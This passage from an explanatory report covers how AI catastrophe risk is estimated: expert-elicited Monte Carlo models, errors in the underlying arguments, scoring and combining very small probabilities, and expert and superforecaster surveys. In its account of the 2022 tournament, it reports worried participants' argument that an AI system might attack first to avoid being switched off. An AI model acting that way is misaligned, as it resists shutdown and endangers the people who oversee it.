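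For each parameter, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value is within the range. This format reduces overconfidence, but a single risk model can require up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the danger in question. Murray and colleagues therefore also tried using language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts gave consistent answers, and their estimates followed the same trend as those of one of two human groups. Because the accuracy of the human estimates is unknown, this agreement does not show that the simulated experts were right.

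The last step combines the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each parameter from the experts' distributions, calculates the resulting risk, and repeats this many times. The output is a range of possible risks instead of a single number.

A small example shows why this is better than multiplying best guesses. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an expert's best guess for each step's probability of success is 1%, but 0.1%, 1% and 10% seem equally likely. Multiplying the best guesses gives one in a million. But the average for each step is 3.7%, so if the three uncertainties are independent, the average overall probability is about 50 times higher. If the three probabilities are all high or all low together, it is more than 300 times higher. To keep some of this correlation, Murray and colleagues take all the values in a given draw from the same expert.

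Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a complete model would include a term for routes that nobody has listed, which they set to zero for simplicity. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average, not the spread of individual outcomes, so the method probably underestimates risk when losses have a heavy tail. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling tail risks separately. They think the method could be adapted to loss of control, but they do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time. Its results so far are therefore more useful for frequent, limited damage than for the rare or gradual outcomes that might be irreversible.

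### What stops the models from being reliable

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a 2026 meeting at which 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed what such models still lack. Its authors include people who developed the leading methods, which makes their list of problems more credible.

The inputs to a step-by-step calculation are weak. A benchmark can show that an AI system has an ability, but not how often anyone would use it or how much harm would follow. Incident reports often omit what AI contributed to an attack. As more attackers use AI, researchers will also find it harder to establish what attacks would look like without it.

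Most models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others. Five parameters have 10 pairs that might be correlated, while ten have 45. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes wider use of Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show which events affect the probability of others. In these networks, a common cause, such as an attacker's skill, can raise several probabilities at once. Murray and colleagues already use a simple version. However, Bayesian networks require more estimates. An event that depends on ten others, each of which either happens or does not, can require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conditional probabilities. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly represent the cycle Kasirzadeh describes, in which computing power and capability increase each other.

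Most models also describe a fixed attack against a fixed defence, while real attackers and defenders react to each other. No set of scenarios covers every danger, so the workshop participants thought many current estimates were lower bounds. A lower bound can help a government choose between precautions against the modelled scenarios, but it cannot show that the total risk is below an acceptable limit.

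Several participants doubted that adding more detail would help. With little data, each added step requires another poorly supported assumption, and the precise result may give a false impression of accuracy.

The most serious obstacle is validation. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but there are no past AI catastrophes to check a model against, and waiting for one would defeat the model's purpose. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. An experiment might measure how much AI helps novices with a single task, and researchers could compare the result with the model's estimate for that step. Such experiments would improve the estimates for early steps in a chain of events, but they can't show whether a society would recover from a collapse.

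### A forecast whose condition came true early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* applied conditional forecasting to a narrower danger. (LLM stands for large language model.) It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without conditions and then assuming several levels of AI ability and several precautions.

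| Condition | Median expert's risk for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to complete a difficult laboratory task | 1.25% |
| The same laboratory ability, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening by suppliers of synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

In the laboratory scenario, the experts estimated that the precautions would remove about nine tenths of the added risk, though this effect was not measured. The screening would cover customers and their orders, and the safeguards would make it harder to trick AI models into helping. The experts therefore expected the danger to depend heavily on what governments and companies did, as well as on what AI could do.

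Most participants expected AI to reach the listed abilities between 2030 and 2040. By April 2025, the institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team on the troubleshooting test. The institute thought AI had probably reached a second listed ability too.

The conditional estimate is now more relevant because AI did reach the threshold by early 2026, as the question had supposed. The median expert's answer for 2028 is therefore 1.5%, not 0.3%. An unconditional forecast would have mixed the experts' view of how dangerous the ability is with their mistaken view of when it would arrive. The 1.5% could still be too high or too low, since experts who misjudged the speed of progress may also have misjudged its effects. Success on a written test may also be weak evidence that AI can help with practical work, which is the gap between benchmarks and harm that worried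 the workshop's participants.

The study covers the first part of a much longer chain of events. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be terrible, but it would fall far below the 10% threshold for a catastrophe, and society would recover.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Multiplying many small factors can produce a tiny probability, but the argument may contain a mistake even if every number looks reasonable. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) showed how to allow for such mistakes.

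Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen in a world where the argument is sound or in one where it is not, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the rule for conditional probabilities, P(X and A) = P(X|A) × P(A), where the vertical bar means "given". The same holds for the second term, which gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

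A safety report normally supplies only P(X|A). Suppose it is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues give the argument a one in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and in that case they put the chance of catastrophe at one in 1,000 as well. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The true estimate is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. People also judge very small probabilities badly, but the possibility of a mistake would remain even if they judged them perfectly.

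An error rate of one in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. One analysis of whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth used about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk.

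That analysis turned out to be flawed because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for observation selection. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so P(X|not A) matters as much as the chance of a flaw.

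P(X|not A) is also the hardest number to estimate. Raising it from one in a million to one in ten, with the other values unchanged, raises the answer from two in a billion to one in 10,000. A critic could therefore make almost any activity look dangerous by choosing a high value. Ord and colleagues reply that where nobody can name a way for an action to cause disaster, as with dropping a pencil, not acting seems just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel out. People can name several ways for advanced AI to cause disaster.

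Correcting for doubt about an argument nearly always raises a one-in-a-billion estimate, but it has much less effect on larger estimates, such as Carlsmith's 5%, and can move them either way. If Carlsmith's argument had a 20% chance of being unsound, and the risk in that case were 1%, the total would be 4.2%. If the risk in that case were 10%, the total would be 6%.

Claims that society would almost certainly recover are easier to overturn. In the earlier example of 20 surviving regions, the chance that all of them failed to rebuild was about one in a million if their outcomes were independent. If there is a 1% chance that the regions share an obstacle, and that obstacle would give them a 50% chance of all failing together, the total rises to about 0.5%, roughly 5,000 times the original figure.

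A second argument can reduce the problem if it does not depend on the first. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being unsound and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. With the other numbers from the safety report, the risk falls to about two in a billion. But if a flaw in the first argument means a 10% chance of a flaw in the second, perhaps because they use the same theory, the risk is about one in 10 million.

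Ord and colleagues found a good example in a later analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, in which each argument covered cases where the earlier ones had failed. The first argument was that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. If that was wrong, the black hole would still have to lose its electric charge quickly to be dangerous, which known physics made unlikely. If both arguments failed, a black hole able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

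Jackson and colleagues similarly recommend building several models of AI risk with different assumptions. Forecasters can be more confident in a result if the models agree, and can compare the models to find which assumptions matter if they don't. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models rely on the same experts or benchmarks, or leave out the same dangers. For example, two groups that used the same language model to simulate their experts could reach the same wrong answer.

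## How well can people judge and score very small probabilities?

Step-by-step models of AI risk take many of their inputs from experts, and a model's result can change tenfold if an expert says 1% where 0.1% would be right. Psychologists and forecasting researchers have tested how well people distinguish such small probabilities, mostly with members of the public and risks much more familiar than the collapse of society.

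### Ignored, then exaggerated

People usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but when a researcher asks them to think about one, they tend to give it too high a probability. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, calls this a "Heisenberg effect", because asking changes the answer. Morris wrote the post with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 existential risk tournament (XPT). The post cites Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on choices between gambles. People in those experiments already knew the odds, so the results are better evidence of how people act on small probabilities than of how they estimate them.

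Causes of death provide a more direct test, because people's estimates can be checked against official statistics. In *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, Pitcan (2026) analysed eleven datasets from eight studies conducted in three countries between 1978 and 2020. Participants estimated how many people die each year from each of up to 41 causes. Pitcan measured the slope of the logarithms of the estimates against the logarithms of the true numbers. A slope of 1 would mean that when one cause kills ten times as many people as another, the estimate for it is also ten times as high. The slopes ranged from 0.42 to 0.72, with a median of 0.48.

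A slope of 0.48 means that people judge a cause that kills 100 times as many people to be only about nine times as deadly. The true numbers spanned a factor of 100,000, which would shrink to about 250 in the estimates. Even after Pitcan allowed for this compression, the typical error ranged from 79% to 197% of the expected answer. These were group estimates from 39 to 85 people, so individuals would have done worse.

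Some compression is sensible, because a person who has no idea how many people die of botulism does well to guess near the middle of the range. But compressed estimates are still a poor guide to the extremes. If a forecaster compressed catastrophic risks in the same way, answers of 1% for a severe disaster and 0.1% for extinction would correspond to true risks that differed by a factor of about 120. Nobody knows whether the same slope applies to catastrophic risks, since people learn about deaths from the news and their own lives, and neither source covers global catastrophes.

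### Percentages or odds

Changing how the question was asked had a much larger effect in a survey attached to the 2022 tournament. The institute asked 912 college graduates some of the tournament's questions and had them answer in percentages. It later surveyed the same group again, this time asking them to fill in the X in "1 in X" and giving them ten examples of known probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president.

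| Event by 2100 | Median answer in percentages | Median answer as "1 in X", with examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, attributes the result to people who give a low number but often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. As an example, Karger recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan wanted to be optimistic and said it was not zero, "maybe like 15%".

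The experiment changed the examples and the format together, so it cannot show which mattered more. In a follow-up, the institute removed the lowest examples, and several participants chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have been badly calibrated, or may have meant only that the risk was very small. Either way, their answers depended on which numbers the researchers listed.

The lower answers should not be taken as participants' true beliefs, nor the percentages dismissed as an illusion. Assuming a constant extinction rate, the fossil record of human-like species implies roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction by 2100. The public's second answer, 1 in 15 million, is more than a thousand times lower. Humans are more numerous and widespread than those species were, which should reduce the risk, but they also have nuclear weapons. Few participants are likely to have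 considered any of this before answering.

The effect may be much weaker among specialists. Many of the tournament's experts had thought about extinction for years and arrived with a number in mind, and superforecasters routinely convert between odds and percentages. But the institute had not yet tried the experiment on either group when Karger gave the interview in 2024. Even a far smaller effect would matter. If the new format lowered experts' answers by a factor of ten rather than 600,000, a 3% risk would become 0.3%.

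### How little a bad forecast costs

Forecasters usually improve by comparing their forecasts with what happened. Karger and colleagues consider tournaments poorly suited to existential risk partly because this feedback comes slowly. Even once the outcome is known, the usual scores give very little feedback on forecasts of rare events.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, define the two most common scores. If p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the Brier score is

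(p − y)²

and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With the sign reversed, so that lower is again better, it is

−log p if the event happens, and −log(1 − p) if it does not

Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe. But the penalty for giving a different one can be very small. If the true chance is q, a forecast of p adds (p − q)² to the expected Brier score. For a true chance of 0.1% and a forecast of 1%, this is 0.009² = 0.000081. Forecasting a 50.9% chance of heads for a fair coin adds the same amount, even though that forecast is almost exactly right and the 1% forecast is ten times too high.

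The table gives the cost of several forecasts of an event with a true chance of 0.1%, using natural logarithms.

| Forecast | Added to expected Brier score | Added to expected logarithmic score | Brier score if the event happens | Logarithmic score if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 | 0.980 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 | 0.9998 | 9.2 |
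| 0 | 0.000001 | Infinite | 1 | Infinite |

If an event's true probability is 0.1%, calling it impossible adds almost nothing to a forecaster's average penalty under the Brier score. Even if the event happens, that forecaster's penalty is 1, compared with 0.998 for someone who forecast 0.1%. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for calling impossible an event that then happens is infinite, so good forecasts on other questions can't offset it. An organiser could prevent this by refusing forecasts below 1%, but then nobody could express a belief of 0.1%.

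Averaging over many questions makes the Brier score's weakness worse. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions that are like coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than chance on the coin-toss questions averages about 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the coin-toss questions gets a better (lower) score of about 0.1. A tournament that ranks people by average Brier score will therefore mostly identify those who are good at forecasting close calls.

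Calibration can also mislead. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster looks worse calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but clearly knew more about the election. The second forecaster does get the better Brier score, for which lower is better, with a total of 0.85 compared with 0.99 for the first.

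Errors in recorded outcomes matter more as events become rarer. Paleka and colleagues mention a set of questions whose outcomes came from an AI search tool with an error rate of 1% to 5%. Suppose 1% of outcomes are wrongly recorded and each event has a true chance of 0.1%. In 10,000 questions, about ten events happen but about 110 are recorded as having happened, so a forecaster who says 1.1% scores better than one who correctly says 0.1%.

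Even a century without a catastrophe can be weak evidence about which of two forecasters is more accurate. Suppose one gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance each year and the other gives it 1%. The probability of a century without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%, under the first forecast and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, under the second, so such a century favours the first by only about 2.5 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 330 years without a catastrophe. For forecasts of 0.01% and 0.1% a year, a century without one favours the lower forecast by only 1.09 to 1. Changing the scoring rule cannot add evidence, because these ratios follow from the forecasts themselves.

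### Judging people only after disasters

After a financial crash or a pandemic, journalists look for the people who predicted it. If forecasts attract attention only when a disaster happens, the people who always predict disaster will seem to be the best forecasters. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) calls this the forecaster's dilemma, a term taken from Lerch and colleagues.

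Suppose a crisis happens in one year out of 50. One forecaster gives a crisis a 90% chance every year, and another gives it 2%. Over the whole period, their average Brier scores are 0.79 and 0.02, and since lower scores are better, the second forecaster is far better. In the crisis year alone they score 0.01 and 0.96, so anyone who looked only at that year would prefer the first. Recording every forecast in advance and scoring all of them, including those for the 49 years without a crisis, avoids this mistake.

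Forecasters benefit from exaggerating the risk of lesser disasters, but an irreversible catastrophe could create the opposite bias. Because of observation selection, people can review extinction forecasts only if humanity has survived. Someone who correctly gave extinction a 5% chance would therefore look like an alarmist to every reviewer.

Hoga and Lehmann's own result concerns when forecasters get paid. Many tournaments score a question as soon as the event happens, but if it never happens, forecasters must wait for the deadline. People prefer to be paid sooner, so they care more about their score in the futures where the event comes early. With two possible payment dates and the Brier score, the forecast that serves them best is

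G = (P + Er)/(1 + Er)

where P is the true chance of the event, E is the chance that it happens early, and r is the extra value they place on an early payment. With P = 5%, E = 3% and r = 10%, they should say 5.3%. In data from a real tournament, Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence that forecasters do shift their answers in this way.

The formula raises a forecast by at most a factor of 1 + r, so impatience of this kind cannot explain the gap between forecasts of 0.01% and 10%. Organisers could remove the incentive by paying everyone on the same date, but few people would work hard for a payment due in 2100.

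### Asking better questions

Morris proposes asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. This suits people who find it easier to compare two risks than to estimate the probability of one. But the comparisons are hard to choose, as the institute's follow-up survey showed. People may give different answers when the list stops at 1 in 300,000 than when it goes down to 1 in 10 million.

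In a comment on Morris's post, Stan Pinsent suggests a method that needs no examples. Forecasters would first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. They would therefore have to consider the difference between 1% and 0.01% before choosing a figure. The idea is sensible, but Pinsent offers no test of it, and the ranges on the form could influence people just as examples do.

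Pinsent also recommends consistency checks. Someone who gives 1% to extinction from any biological cause and 0.8% to extinction from natural pandemics could be asked whether natural pandemics account for 80% of the danger. Such checks catch contradictions but do little to show whether the overall level is right. In the public survey, the median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. Each pair of medians is internally consistent, but the medians from the two formats differ by a factor of more than half a million.

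Another reader, Vasco Grilo, suspects that some forecasters answer an easier question than the one they were asked. The tournament's extinction threshold was a population of about 5,000, which would require 99.99994% of people to die. Grilo guesses that many participants were imagining losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million survivors. Asking about several levels of loss would show whether forecasters distinguish them. The difference matters for irreversibility because 80 million survivors would have a much better chance of rebuilding than 5,000.

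Researchers can test all these methods on risks whose size they know. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger suggests asking people in different ways for the chance of being killed by lightning or a falling fridge, and seeing which way gets the most accurate answers. Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment of this kind. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers, though Karger warned that this might not hold up with more data. Even if a method helps people express small probabilities, they may not know enough about AI to estimate its risks well.

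### Scores designed for rare events

Some researchers have designed new scores instead. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, wanted to compare methods for estimating how often a language model produces a particular output, at probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For a true probability q and an estimate p, their penalty is

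∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The first factor grows with the estimate's distance from the truth. The second gives more weight to errors near zero, and α sets how much more. The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu then rescale the result so that an estimate that is off by a factor of ten gets about the same penalty whether the true chance is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion.

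The user's choice of α determines which kind of error is penalised more heavily. For an event with a true chance of 0.1%, the Brier score penalises a tenfold overestimate 100 times as heavily as a tenfold underestimate, and the logarithmic score about five times as heavily. With α = 1.5 and a negligible ε, the new penalty treats the two equally. With α = 2, it penalises the underestimate about five times as heavily, which may suit someone who would rather have a false alarm than miss a catastrophe. In Parulekar and Liu's experiments, a method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalised more heavily, while a less biased method often did better when both errors counted equally.

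Calculating the penalty requires the true probability. The researchers could establish this for small language models, but nobody has it for the collapse of society. They did not test the penalty on human forecasters, though it could help score people's estimates of lightning strikes and similar risks.

Warning systems that must either sound an alarm or stay silent have a related problem. If an event happens once in 1,000 cases, a system that never sounds the alarm is right 99.9% of the time. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, shows that several popular measures push users towards always or never sounding the alarm as events become rarer. The proposed alternative is

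hit rate/(α × false-alarm rate + 1 − α)

where the hit rate is the share of events that set off the alarm, the false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that do, and α, a different quantity from Parulekar and Liu's, expresses how much the user minds false alarms. With α = 0.99, a system that never sounds the alarm scores 0 and one that always does scores 1. A system that catches 80% of events, with false alarms in 1% of other cases, scores about 40. How rare the event is does not enter the formula. The measure gave stable results in simulations down to one event in a million, and sensible cut-offs for predicting loan defaults. But banks see many defaults, and without any past events there is no hit rate to calculate.

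### Combining forecasts that differ a thousandfold

Organisers usually publish one number for a whole panel. The method they use to combine the members' answers makes little difference when the members roughly agree, but when the answers differ by orders of magnitude, it can affect that number more than anything the panel discussed.

Suppose five forecasters give a catastrophe probabilities of 1 in 10 million, 1 in 100,000, 1%, 5% and 20%. The mean is the sum of these probabilities divided by five, and the median is the middle one. To get the geometric mean of odds, the organiser converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability.

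| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five forecasts above | 5.2% | 1% | 0.067% |
| Highest forecast rises to 60% | 13.2% | 1% | 0.096% |
| Lowest forecast falls to 1 in 10 billion | 5.2% | 1% | 0.017% |
| Lowest forecast falls to zero | 5.2% | 1% | 0 |

The most worried member's forecast accounts for more than three quarters of the original mean, while the least worried member's has almost no effect on it. The geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive to the lowest answers. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, so it would stay at 1% even if the two forecasters with the highest answers became certain of disaster.

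Each method suits a different view of why the panel disagrees. If exactly one of the five forecasters is right, and each is equally likely to be, the probability is the mean. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all five share the same basic understanding and their errors are as likely to be tenfold too high as tenfold too low. The median is a reasonable defence against a few careless answers. People disagree about how the world works when they forecast AI catastrophe, so the view behind the mean seems closer to the truth than the view behind the geometric mean, but it is also a strong assumption that each forecaster is equally likely to be right. Publishing every individual forecast lets readers choose how to combine them.

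Members of real forecasting panels can disagree widely about small probabilities. When the 2022 tournament's forecasts of extinction through AI are converted to yearly risks, their arithmetic mean is about 22 times their geometric mean. That comparison excludes seven answers of exactly zero, any one of which would make the geometric mean zero.

An answer of zero, or of 1 in 10 million, also implies more certainty than most arguments can support. Suppose the two most confident members of the invented panel apply the correction that Ord and colleagues recommend, each allowing a 1% chance that their reasoning is unsound and, in that case, a 1% chance of catastrophe. Both forecasts rise to about 1 in 10,000. The panel's mean and median hardly change, but its geometric mean of odds rises more than sixfold, to 0.43%.

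## What probabilities have experts, superforecasters and AI models given?

Published forecasts of disaster from AI range from one in a million to near certainty. Much of that range comes from people answering different questions. Even on the same question, experts and superforecasters have differed by a factor of five or more.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, they were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team also wrote a summary of its main arguments.

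The outcomes for 2100 will be known too late to reward anyone, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and the closest predictions received the highest scores. Good written explanations could win prizes too.

With the 10% threshold for a catastrophe, the median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing one by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing extinction. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of catastrophe and a 0.38% chance of extinction.

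Dividing the probability of extinction from AI by the probability of an AI catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely forecasters thought such a catastrophe was to end in extinction. The result is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe a 4% probability, nearly twice that of an AI one, but they gave extinction through nuclear weapons only 0.074%, a ratio of less than 2%. They apparently thought that an AI catastrophe, if it happened, was about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to kill nearly everyone. These ratios have the same limits as the one for all causes in the first section.

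According to the teams' summaries, sceptics thought that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little from hunting them down. They also expected people to keep AI away from critical systems. More worried participants replied that the gains in efficiency would lead people to hand over those systems, that an AI system might attack first to avoid being switched off, and that it might need to succeed only once.

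Doubts about whether advanced AI would arrive explain part of the superforecasters' low figures. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the median superforecaster's probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median expert's from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. The expert median was about nine times the superforecaster median without the assumption, six times with it, and little more than twice for extinction by 2200. This suggests that the groups disagreed about timing as well as about how dangerous AGI would be. The comparison is not exact, because the organisers did not specify in the later survey that AI had to cause the extinction.

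Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a reader's comment under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that quotes the full report. Concern about AI catastrophe is common in the effective altruism movement. Another reader points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risks, so their answers may reflect a general outlook on danger as well as knowledge of each subject.

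Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The people who best predicted others' answers, as measured by reciprocal score, were less worried than the rest. Among the top fifth, the median probability of extinction through AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. But that top fifth contained only five AI experts, and the superforecasters may have scored well because they belong to a small community whose members know one another's opinions.

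### The expert panel of 2026

The institute's 2026 survey was the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and ran from 19 May to 10 June. The median expert gave an AI catastrophe a probability of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

The figure for 2100 is less than half of the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, even though AI improved enormously in between. The two panels had different members, so this is only weak evidence that experts have become less worried. The near-term figures, however, imply a risk per year about 50% higher in the later survey. The 2022 panel gave 0.35% for just over eight years, and the 2026 panel gave 0.3% for about four and a half.

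In LEAP's slow-progress scenario, where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, where AI at least matches the best humans by 2030, the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

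The conditional figures also suggest how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. If progress could only be slow or rapid, an overall risk of 2% by 2050 would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress, since 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. This is a rough estimate, because medians don't have to combine this way and progress could fall between the two scenarios. Someone who thinks rapid progress is much more likely than 25% should put more weight on the higher figures.

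Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid AI progress would leave less time for laws and institutions to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share of the risk was about 30%.

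Nearly everyone with relevant experience thought much smaller disasters were likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, had an even chance of coming by 2035. They most often expected it to result from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

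An AI catastrophe would also count as one of these harm events, so based on the experts' figures, the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 if at least one major harm event happens by then is about 3% (2% ÷ 62%). This is a rough estimate of P(severe, given shock), the second factor in the first section's product.

LEAP experts also forecast how many of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. Only China and Russia are now, according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. The median expert expected roughly the same number in 2040, but gave about a 25% chance of four or more if AI progress is rapid, and 5% of five or more. An AI-enabled dictatorship would probably have to begin with such a change, but these forecasts don't cover how long it would last.

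The median expert and the median superforecaster also gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because the models were already public. Such questions are an imperfect measure of society's ability to correct mistakes, because a government can respond forcefully to a danger without meeting the terms of the forecast.

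### A panel with much higher numbers

In the same month, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported another survey, in which 272 experts judged how much harm each of 24 kinds of AI risk would do between late 2025 and late 2030. On average, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance each of causing catastrophic harm. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. These results appear to show a far greater danger than the LEAP survey, in which the median expert gave all AI catastrophes together only a 0.3% chance over nearly the same period.

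The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. According to IDM, the panel came from 37 countries and included people from universities, industry, government and civil society. Most of the gap probably comes from the definition of catastrophe, since neither the method nor the panel's breadth would explain such a large one.

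The Delphi panel's threshold of a million deaths is less than an eight-hundredth of LEAP's, and its alternative threshold of $100 billion in losses is lower still. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) treats 100,000 deaths and $220 billion of damage as equally severe in its questions about AI incidents. At that rate, $100 billion is equivalent to about 45,000 deaths, which is about 22 times lower than the panel's threshold for deaths.

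News reports such as Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the threshold as a single event, but some panellists counted losses spread across the economy. One called the question "severely flawed", according to PPC Land, a trade news site. The panellist noted that if 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 each lost a year's work to AI, the damage would exceed $1 million even if everyone else benefited. By the same reasoning, a year of unemployment for two million such workers would be a $100 billion catastrophe.

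For its 10% figures, the Delphi panel also assumed that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI risks, while LEAP's overall forecasts included whatever response each expert expected. When the panel assumed practical safeguards, only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, though all stayed above 5%. The different assumptions about safeguards therefore explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

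The Delphi figures are probably higher partly because Saeri and colleagues report means, while LEAP reports medians. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) cites a separate survey of 1,321 AI researchers in which the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%.

Readers also can't add up the 24 probabilities, because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but only if the risks were independent, and overlapping risks are not. The panel did not estimate the chance that at least one of the 24 would cause a catastrophe.

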